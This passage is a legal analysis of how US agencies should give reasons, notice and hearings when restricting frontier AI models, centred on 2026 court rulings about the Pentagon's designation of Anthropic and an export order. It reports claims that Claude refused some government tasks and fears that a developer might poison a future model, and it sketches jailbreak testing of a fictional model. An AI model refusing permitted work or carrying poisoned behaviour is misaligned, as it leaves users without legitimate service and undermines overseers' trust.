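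The commitment is risky because an official may not yet know the right rule. Sherwin, discussing Schauer's work, writes that judges' explanations create rules for future cases, and that research on decision-making suggests the dispute in front of judges can bias their thinking. An official alarmed by one jailbreak could similarly write a standard that makes little sense for the next model. Officials could reduce this risk by labeling early standards as provisional and revising them openly, as *Fox* allows.

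Mashaw is more concerned with legitimacy in *Small Things like Reasons are Put in a Jar* (2001). Most officials are unelected, and their claim to obedience depends partly on showing that they applied public standards to the facts. Kochan (2026) quotes Mashaw's remark that unreasoned authority treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power".

Sceptics will reply that officials decide first and have lawyers write the reasons afterwards, and the later history of *Chenery* supports them. When the case came back, the Commission reaffirmed its order, having heard no new evidence, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. In Justice Murphy's words, it "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Supreme Court upheld the order. In the car case the result did change, and by 1986 Judge Starr was reviewing a new rule that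 phased in automatic restraints. Two cases cannot show which outcome is typical, and Stiglitz, in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, finds surprisingly little empirical research on official reason-giving. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that accepting later reasons is sometimes sensible, which seems right when sending a case back would only produce the same decision with a better explanation.

In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people tended to defend their decisions if they learned only afterwards that they would have to justify them. People thought more self-critically if they knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience cared how people reached the decision, whereas accountability for the outcome alone could make them more committed to a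 bad choice. Many of these experiments used students and low stakes, so it is uncertain how well they predict the behaviour of a cabinet secretary.

Still, the findings suggest that officials should have to write their reasons before a decision takes effect, for a reviewer whose preferences they cannot guess. They also suggest judging officials on how they weighed the evidence rather than on outcomes, which are a poor guide when disasters are rare. A reckless release will usually cause no catastrophe, and nobody can observe the attacks that a restriction prevented.

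### Deference when the science is uncertain

Courts are especially reluctant to overrule agencies on unsettled scientific questions. The best-known example is the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), which came out 18 days before the seatbelt decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told reactor licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. The Commission admitted that water might enter a storage site and carry radioactive material out, and called the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". An environmental group objected that if boards had to assume zero release, this uncertainty could never affect a licence.

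The Court upheld the assumption without dissent, for three reasons. First, the Commission used it only to license individual reactors, while other programmes dealt with how and where to store the waste. Second, its figure of zero was one entry in a table that deliberately overstated other releases, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed. Third, the Commission was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

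An AI regulator would cite this case, but a judge could still check much of the regulator's reasoning. Justice O'Connor's opinion contrasted scientific predictions with "simple findings of fact". An agency is making a prediction when it says that public access to Fable 5 would lead to a serious cyberattack, but whether GPT-5.5 completed the same hacking tasks is much closer to a simple fact. A judge can also ask whether the agency disclosed what it did not know and did the work behind its estimate, as the nuclear staff did when they modelled the flow of contaminated water and estimated the chance of a meteor strike. Courts defer to an agency because of its expertise, so they should defer less if officials ignored their own testers.

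Deference also protects decisions to accept a risk. The waste rule made reactors easier to license, and the losing challengers were worried about harm. An AI regulator could similarly count a danger as zero because its tests cannot measure it. Before accepting this, a court should look for offsetting caution of the kind the nuclear regulator showed. For example, the AI regulator could assume that attackers will get more out of a model than the testers did.

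### Reasons for a decision about a model

A statement of reasons about a model should begin with the capability at issue, described as something an evaluator can test. An evaluator can test whether a model "takes control of a simulated company network", but Sacks's phrase "the operability of a cyber weapon" is too vague to test. The statement should also give the threshold, which is the test result at which the agency restricts a model. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether a 35% success rate is alarming or acceptable.

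Two honest teams can get very different results from the same model if they test it under different conditions. The statement should therefore identify the version tested and report whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had, how long it could work and how much help it got from human experts. Companies already publish some of this in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

Officials should also report how many attempts they made. If a model fails a task in all 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate (roughly, the range of rates compatible with the result) still extends to about 17%. Even a low success rate may be dangerous if attackers can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

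An adequate statement also compares the model with those already available. The members of Congress who questioned Lutnick asked specifically about open-weight models. An equally capable rival would weaken the case for a restriction, as with GPT-5.5. But developers should not be able to justify every release by pointing to an equally dangerous rival, because two such models can do more damage than one, especially if they have different weaknesses.

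In the statement, the agency should then explain which safeguards and narrower restrictions it considered, and why it found them sufficient or insufficient. Last, it should explain what would change its decision. The members of Congress asked separate questions about what it would take to rescind the licence requirement, restore public access and grant a licence, because any of these could in principle have allowed Anthropic to regain customers. The statement for a decision to release a model should describe the evidence that would lead to the model's withdrawal.

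### An illustration

The following example is fictional. An agency sends a developer this notice:

> The agency has determined that Model K poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The developer must suspend public access immediately.

An adequate version could read:

> 1. The agency is suspending general public access to Model K because attackers can use it to take over company networks.
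> 2. The agency's published standard calls for restriction if a model takes over the agency's test network in more than 10% of attempts and clearly outperforms models already available to the public.
> 3. Testers used the public version with its safeguards on. They applied a recently reported jailbreak and allowed up to 500 steps per attempt. The model succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts, or 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 52%.
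> 4. The result may overstate the danger to a well-run company because nobody was defending the test network. It may understate what a patient attacker could do because testers spent only two days improving the jailbreak.
> 5. The best model already available to the public succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts under the same conditions, with the best jailbreak known for it.
> 6. The developer reported 2 successes in 40 attempts with a limit of 100 steps. The agency gives this less weight because a real attacker would not face that limit.
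> 7. The agency considered blocking only network-security tasks, but the jailbreak defeated a trial version of that block in 11 of 40 attempts. Sixty verified customers, including hospitals, may keep using the model to find flaws in their own systems.
> 8. The agency will lift the suspension if no more than 4 of 100 attempts succeed in a new test under the same conditions. That would put the upper end of the confidence interval just below 10%. The agency will finish the test within five working days of receiving a fix.

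The developer can now argue that 500 steps is unrealistic, or fix the jailbreak, knowing what result it needs. A competitor can see how its own model would be treated. Someone who thinks sixty exceptions are too many can object to them, and none of these readers has learned how the jailbreak works.

The agency could use the same format to clear a model. But 20 failures in 20 attempts would not clear a new model held to the condition in item 8, because the confidence interval would still reach 17%.

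## Notice and a hearing, and two court rulings on Anthropic

Written reasons are most useful to people who can still respond to them. A hearing can let someone respond before a decision takes effect, which US lawyers call pre-deprivation process, or afterwards, which they call post-deprivation process. Neither requires a courtroom, and an exchange of letters is often enough. In 2026, two federal courts disagreed about which kind of hearing the Pentagon owed Anthropic when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

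### Who has a right to be heard

Due process does not protect a good reputation by itself. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had put a man on a flyer of "active shoplifters" although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that the damage to his reputation did not entitle him to a hearing.

Due process protects reputation when the government damages it and takes away a legal right at the same time, which lawyers call "stigma-plus". Officials in Wisconsin could post notices naming people as excessive drinkers, which made it illegal to sell them alcohol. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a woman named in such a notice should have had a chance to contest it first. For a company that sells to the government, the lost right is usually the right to compete for contracts on the same terms as everyone else, although it has no right to win one.

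The right to a hearing also depends on whether the government is making a general rule or deciding one case. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court let Colorado raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% without hearing each owner. An agency could likewise set one threshold for all frontier models without hearing every developer. But it might have to give a developer a hearing before finding that that developer's model had crossed the threshold.

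Customers have a weaker claim to a hearing than developers do. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials had moved to end a nursing home's eligibility for public funding, and residents who might have to leave wanted a hearing first. The Court ruled against them because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. A hospital that loses access to a restricted model would probably be denied a hearing for the same reason. People who fear that a model is dangerous have an even weaker claim, because a government that clears the model has taken nothing from them. Any right they have to be heard before a release must come from a statute.

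### Weighing the value of a hearing

When someone does have a protected interest, courts decide how much procedure it requires with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had concluded that George Eldridge was no longer disabled and stopped his benefits, and he argued that they should have given him an oral hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. the importance of what the person stands to lose
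2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, officials relied mainly on medical reports, and he could get a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. Lawyers often cite the case to show that a later hearing can be enough. But Eldridge got more than Anthropic did, because before his payments stopped, officials had sent him their tentative conclusion and the reasons for it, and he had replied in writing.

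A made-up example shows how the factors interact. Suppose a wrongful suspension would cost a developer $50 million, and allowing three days for a written reply would cut the chance of a mistake from 20% to 10%. The reply would save about $5 million on average, so the suspension should wait for it unless the expected harm from three more days of public access is greater. Courts do not do this arithmetic, and nobody can price a possible cyberattack precisely, but the example shows why it is hard to justify refusing a short exchange of letters unless the danger is immediate.

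### Prior notice in security cases

Courts have applied the same test to national security decisions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on several of these cases when she ruled for Anthropic in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*.

The most influential case is *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), on the government's power to designate foreign terrorist organisations. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies, held that the State Department had followed the statute but violated the Constitution. The department should have notified the group before designating it, disclosed the unclassified evidence and accepted at least a written rebuttal, unless it could show a particular need to act without warning.

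*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) extended this approach to business deals. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon, and the president ordered it to sell them. The company had presented its side to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such purchases, but it could not answer the government's actual concerns because it didn't know the evidence behind them. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it.

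*Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012) shows when the government may act before giving notice. The Treasury froze the assets of an Oregon charity that it suspected of supporting terrorism. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, accepted that a warning would have let the charity move its money. But it found that the Treasury had violated due process by leaving the charity to guess at the reasons for months afterwards. The court concluded that this violation had not affected the outcome.

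On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit decided *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*. The Pentagon had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". According to Judge Lin, the court found that the listing amounted to stigma-plus because it hurt Hesai's reputation and automatically disqualified the company from certain government contracts and financial assistance. The court concluded that the Pentagon should have given notice first, since it had shown no specific need for haste. It also refused to presume that a reply from Hesai would have made no difference.

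The next day, Anthropic's lawyers sent the D.C. Circuit a letter attaching a new decision, almost certainly *Hesai*. Anthropic had a case pending before the same court, and the ruling seemed to help Anthropic a great deal.

### The Pentagon's two designations

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

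On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that the decision was final. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

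Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, lets agency heads exclude risky information technology from their contracts and subcontracts. Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9.

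### A mistake that a letter could have corrected

In the California case, Judge Lin found that the government had plainly damaged Anthropic's reputation by officially treating it as an adversary of the United States, and that it had taken away the company's right to compete for federal work. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the government's actions on March 26.

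The Pentagon's entire analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. But once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change on its own, and updating it means installing a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first.

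Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on March 17. A week later he filed a second declaration that omitted the warning and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. Judge Lin answered that this risk could not be urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

Judge Lin pointed out that Anthropic knew the Pentagon objected to its contract terms but discovered the factual basis for the designation only through its lawsuit. The government could argue that months of negotiation and an explicit threat gave Anthropic plenty of warning. But Anthropic knew from the threat only what would happen if it refused to give in, not which facts it needed to dispute. With proper notice, it could have explained in a short letter how its models run on military systems, and the Pentagon could have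 checked the explanation with its own engineers.

The government also pointed to steps Anthropic could take after the designation, such as asking the Pentagon to reconsider or going to court. Judge Lin accepted that a later hearing can be enough in a real emergency. She also expected many designations under § 3252 to be lawful without advance notice, since the targets will often be foreign actors with no due process rights. But the government had offered no evidence that it needed to move quickly against Anthropic. It also could not claim a need for secrecy, because it had filed the whole administrative record on the court's public docket.

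### The rulings on reasons

Judge Lin separately found that the designation violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. She read this as covering hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The Pentagon suggested that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, but never explained why hard bargaining would lead to sabotage.

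The statute also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He wrote that none were available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a particular alternative, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. This omission resembles the missing airbag analysis in the car safety case. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

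The choice of assessor was another problem. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who wrote the memo, was in charge of research and engineering and was negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic at the time. Even an honest negotiator would struggle to assess the other party impartially.

Judge Lin concluded from these irregularities and the timing that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Every supporting document was dated after Hegseth's announcement, except for a contractor's report that contained no evidence of the alleged risks. On March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin held that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First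 Amendment.

The email was not in the administrative record, but she admitted it because there were already strong signs of bad faith. She also used a declaration from an Anthropic executive to understand how the models worked, since the record contained nothing about this. A prior hearing would also help judges, because the developer's technical answer would already be in the record when the case reached court.

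Other agencies had dropped Claude after Trump's post, several of them within hours. Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 558) forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority. The agencies said they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin disagreed and held that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had violated section 558 by carrying out unconstitutional directives. The claim failed against five others, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had reached a final decision.

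Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic was even harder to defend. The government conceded that he had no power to impose it, then argued that he could not have meant what he wrote in his post. Judge Lin treated the post as a final decision that a court could review. Otherwise officials could avoid review by skipping the required procedure.

She set aside the designation and barred the agencies from enforcing the directives, but the Pentagon could still stop using Claude by lawful means. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran* and *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors, and it left the designations in force while sending them back to the agencies. A developer that proves only that it should have had a hearing may therefore remain restricted while the agency arranges one.

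In April, the government had appealed Judge Lin's preliminary order. The Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and it was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Section 4713 normally requires an agency head to give notice and a chance to respond before making a determination. The agency head can postpone both if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must provide them as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. Hegseth acted under this exception.

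The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the Pentagon had not used a less intrusive measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that did not trust the company could simply stop doing business with it.

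Anthropic meanwhile used its later hearing to ask the Pentagon to reconsider. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3. Anthropic challenged that decision as well.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair opportunity to contest it. The majority also rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

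Katsas found ample support for the Pentagon's view of the risk. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

Judge Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same incidents and found them much less serious. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software vendor. The company took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

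The two appeal judges in the majority also read their statute, section 4713, more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this required bad intentions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

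In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the best case for the majority's approach, arguing that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology may endanger an operation even if it doesn't intend sabotage. But most software licences contain some restrictions, so this argument could classify many ordinary suppliers as security risks.

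Henderson's dissent was entirely about this definition, according to CCIA. She thought the statute did not cover Anthropic, so she did not need to decide when the company should have had its hearing.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

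### Why the courts disagreed

| | California court (§ 3252) | D.C. Circuit (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The government offered no evidence of it | The majority accepted immediate action followed by a hearing |
| Prior notice under the statute | Not required | Required except in urgent cases |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Central facts | Anthropic cannot reach models that the Pentagon has installed | Claude has refused some government tasks |
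| Deference | Even the greatest deference could not make up for missing evidence | National security judgments call for "more deference" |

The wording of the statutes explains some of the disagreement. Anthropic could fall under § 4713, which refers to a person, but not § 3252, which refers to an adversary, because a company that openly insists on its contract terms is hard to call an adversary. The wording does not settle the matter, because both definitions also mention sabotage and malicious functions, which let Henderson read even the broader one as requiring bad intentions.

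The differences between the statutes explain much less of the courts' disagreement about the hearing. Hegseth made both designations of Anthropic on the same day, and the same Constitution applied to both. Section 4713 let him postpone notice in an emergency, but the D.C. Circuit itself had held in 2001 that an agency can follow a statute and still violate due process. Both courts accepted that a real emergency can justify a later hearing. They disagreed about whether this was a real emergency, and apparently about how much proof to require.

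Judge Lin's conclusion seems better on the question of urgency. The Pentagon had some reason to hurry, because the country was at war and a model that refuses a task at the wrong moment could get people killed. But it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so waiting a few days for a written reply would have added little risk. Even if it urgently needed to stop contractors from building Claude into more systems, it could have paused new installations while it waited.

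Deference is a poor reason to accept the Pentagon's haste. Under Justice O'Connor's distinction in the nuclear waste case, courts should defer to predictions about whether an unreliable model would endanger an operation, but whether officials had time to send a letter and read the answer is a simple question of fact. Judges can examine it by looking at what the officials were doing that week, when Michael was exchanging draft contracts with Amodei.

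Judge Lin also focused on different facts than the D.C. Circuit did. She focused on Michael's false claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, while the D.C. Circuit focused on the restrictions that really are trained into Claude. A prior hearing would have corrected the false claim, but it might not have persuaded officials who objected to any restrictions at all.

The Pentagon's decision in June to reaffirm the designation can support either side. Perhaps Anthropic had nothing to add that would have changed officials' minds. Or perhaps Hegseth had made it too hard for them to change course by publicly calling the decision final and accusing the company of "betrayal". The experiments on accountability that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed give some support to the second explanation. Under *Hesai*, a court should not assume that an earlier reply would have been useless merely because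 a later one failed, which is a sensible way to handle this uncertainty.

### From buying models to permitting them

Both Anthropic cases concern what the government buys, and neither court suggested that the Pentagon had to keep using Claude. A regulator that takes a model off the market stops the developer from selling to everyone else as well, so the developer should have a stronger claim under the first *Mathews* factor.

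Stigma-plus may be less useful when officials delay a launch. Trump and Hegseth denounced Anthropic in public, but officials can delay a launch without accusing anyone, as they did with GPT-5.6. Without a public accusation, the developer would have to show that it had a property right in releasing the model. A developer still waiting for permission would face the same difficulty as the teacher in *Roth*.

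The concern about risk of error also applies well to decisions about frontier models. Michael misunderstood how Anthropic's models run on military systems, and the dispute over Fable 5 in June also depended on technical facts that the developer was well placed to address. In both cases officials could have sent a short description of the problem and asked for a reply.

The government can have a stronger case for acting before a hearing when a model is public. The Pentagon could protect itself by declining to install the next version of Claude. Nobody has that kind of control over a model that millions of people can already use, and a jailbreak can spread within hours. If officials had evidence in June that attackers were about to exploit the Fable 5 jailbreak, they had a better reason to act first than the Pentagon had in March. But they would need to show that evidence, just as the Treasury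 could point to the risk that a suspected charity would move its money.

There is usually much less reason to hurry before a model's release. The public is not yet using the model, so officials can keep it off the market for another week while they read the developer's reply. A prior hearing is therefore easiest to provide while the developer is still waiting for permission. But the developer's constitutional right to a hearing is also weakest at that stage, so Congress would have to write the right into a statute.

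## Judicial review and who can ask for it

A developer that gets no hearing before a decision can still ask a court to review it afterwards. Before a judge considers whether the decision was lawful, the challenger normally has to show that the agency has finished deciding, that the decision harmed the challenger, that Congress has not barred the lawsuit and that the dispute has not ended.

### Final decisions and injured challengers

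Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a decision is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 12 easily meets this test because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it ignored the letter.

A decision can also be final without forbidding anything. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps formally found that peat companies' land contained federally protected waters. The Supreme Court let the companies sue immediately, because the opposite finding would have given them legal protection if they dug without a permit. By the same reasoning, a developer might be able to challenge a formal finding that its model is dangerous if the finding increased its legal risk.

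The challenger also needs standing, the legal right to bring a challenge. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) requires a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court can redress. A developer that loses its product meets these conditions, but it may not want to sue officials it is negotiating with, and in June 2026 a customer sued instead.

### Legion LegalTech's suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depends on Anthropic's models. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to annul the June order. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, whom the order directly barred from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit and, when asked about it, pointed to an earlier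 statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and argued that a company cannot regain the competitive ground it loses during a suspension. The government could have replied that Anthropic itself had switched off the models for everyone, but the order cut off the Canadian developers directly, and courts allow suits over injuries that result from someone else's predictable reaction to a government decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), states could challenge a census question about citizenship because it would predictably discourage some households from responding, which would cost the states money.

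Customers therefore have a better chance of getting into court than of getting a hearing beforehand. The nursing home residents in *O'Bannon* had no right to a hearing because the government had harmed them only indirectly, but indirect harm can be enough for standing. Legion also claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion may have hoped the court would see a contract as more like property, which due process protects.

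Legion's legal claims were weaker than its claim to standing. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. It also argued that the models counted as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from restrictions under IEEPA. But Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick had relied on export-control law, which lacks that protection.

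### What the export-control exemption leaves

The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act had a more basic problem, because section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from the Act's rules on public comment, hearings, brief statements of grounds and court review. A challenger therefore cannot ask a judge to apply the test from the car safety case to an is-informed letter. The exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request records, although the government may have other grounds for withholding them.

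Under one of the two exceptions to the exemption, the department must offer a formal hearing before it can impose a civil fine for breaking the export rules. Oddly, this means Anthropic could have become entitled to a hearing by defying the letter but not by obeying it. The exemption goes back decades. According to a National Academies publication, the 1979 export law was the only major export-control statute that exempted the Commerce Department from this kind of court review.

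A challenger can still argue that the department acted *ultra vires* (outside its legal powers) or violated the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how difficult the first argument is. The Commerce Department put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List after concluding that it used forced labour. Those on the list generally cannot receive American exports.

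Changji disputed the finding, but its appeal was about the statute. The provision creating the list refers to a passage about weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure, and only a different passage mentions human rights. Judge Katsas, who later wrote the D.C. Circuit's decision against Anthropic, replied that another provision lets the department take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law, unless the law prohibits it.

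To win, Changji had to show that the department had plainly violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of a statute is not enough, and courts defer more to the agency when the statute concerns national security. The court repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It also doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own regulations.

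This would have hurt Legion, because some of the best arguments against the June order come from the export regulations and the bureau's own opinions on cloud software. The House's bill on remote access would not have helped much either. When Changji cited a pending bill that would have added human rights to the relevant passage, the court answered that the bill could simply settle an existing dispute about what the law meant.

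Rozenshtein called the legal framework behind the June order "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review called it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model's technology. Both could be right, and the government might then lose under ordinary review but win under *ultra vires* review. A challenger might have a better argument under section 4817, because a judge could enforce that section's requirements for an interagency process and public notice without deciding what counts as an export. But the government would reply that the military-intelligence rule alone justified the letter.

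Courts are more willing to hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a former CIA employee said the agency had dismissed him for being gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge his dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act but could bring constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly excluded them. Lawfare applied this reasoning to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, since the relevant limit on review does not mention constitutional claims. Section 4821 does not mention them either, so a developer could still argue that an export order was retaliation for its views. Judge Lin accepted such an argument against the Pentagon, finding that it had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

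### The appeal inside the Commerce Department

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has its own appeal procedure. Part 756 of the export regulations, *Appeals and Judicial Review*, lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action appeal to the under secretary who heads the bureau. The appeal must arrive within 45 days, with a full written argument. The appellant may request an informal hearing, which the under secretary can refuse. The procedure excludes some decisions, including those on requests to leave the Entity List, but the exclusions do not mention is-informed letters.

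The under secretary must decide "within a reasonable time" and give written reasons, so an appeal could have produced the explanation that was missing in June. But the order stays in force during an appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. The under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order in Congress a few weeks later, and he would have been reviewing a letter from his superior, Lutnick. This procedure may correct a misunderstanding about a product, but it is a poor check on a decision the secretary made personally.

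Moloney (2025) criticises Entity List decisions for their delays and lack of transparency, and wants officials to give each listed party a factual justification and cite the specific provision of the export law behind the listing. Citing the provision would also help in court, because a judge cannot easily tell whether an agency has exceeded its powers without knowing which power it claims to have used.

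### When the government lifts the order

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a lawsuit against a government order usually becomes moot when the government lifts the order. Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, and the court never decided the question the suit raised. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had been about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

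A court can also erase a ruling against the government if the government drops the challenged policy during an appeal. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the State Department had been refusing a company's applications to export arms. It dropped the policy while the company's appeal was pending. Less than a month later, the court dismissed the appeal and erased the lower court's decision, leaving open whether the Administrative Procedure Act applies to arms-export licences. In 2025, the D.C. Circuit also erased a ruling after the Defense Department withdrew a policy on noncitizens in the armed forces, because the court saw no sign that the department was trying to escape review. A developer could therefore win in a lower court and get its model back, but lose the precedent that would have protected it next time.

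Courts make an exception when the government could easily resume what it was doing. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List after he sued, and said it would not put him back based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing again. A developer could use this exception if officials lifted a restriction without admitting a mistake. Kessler's remark about having "tools at our disposal" would be useful evidence that they might reimpose it.

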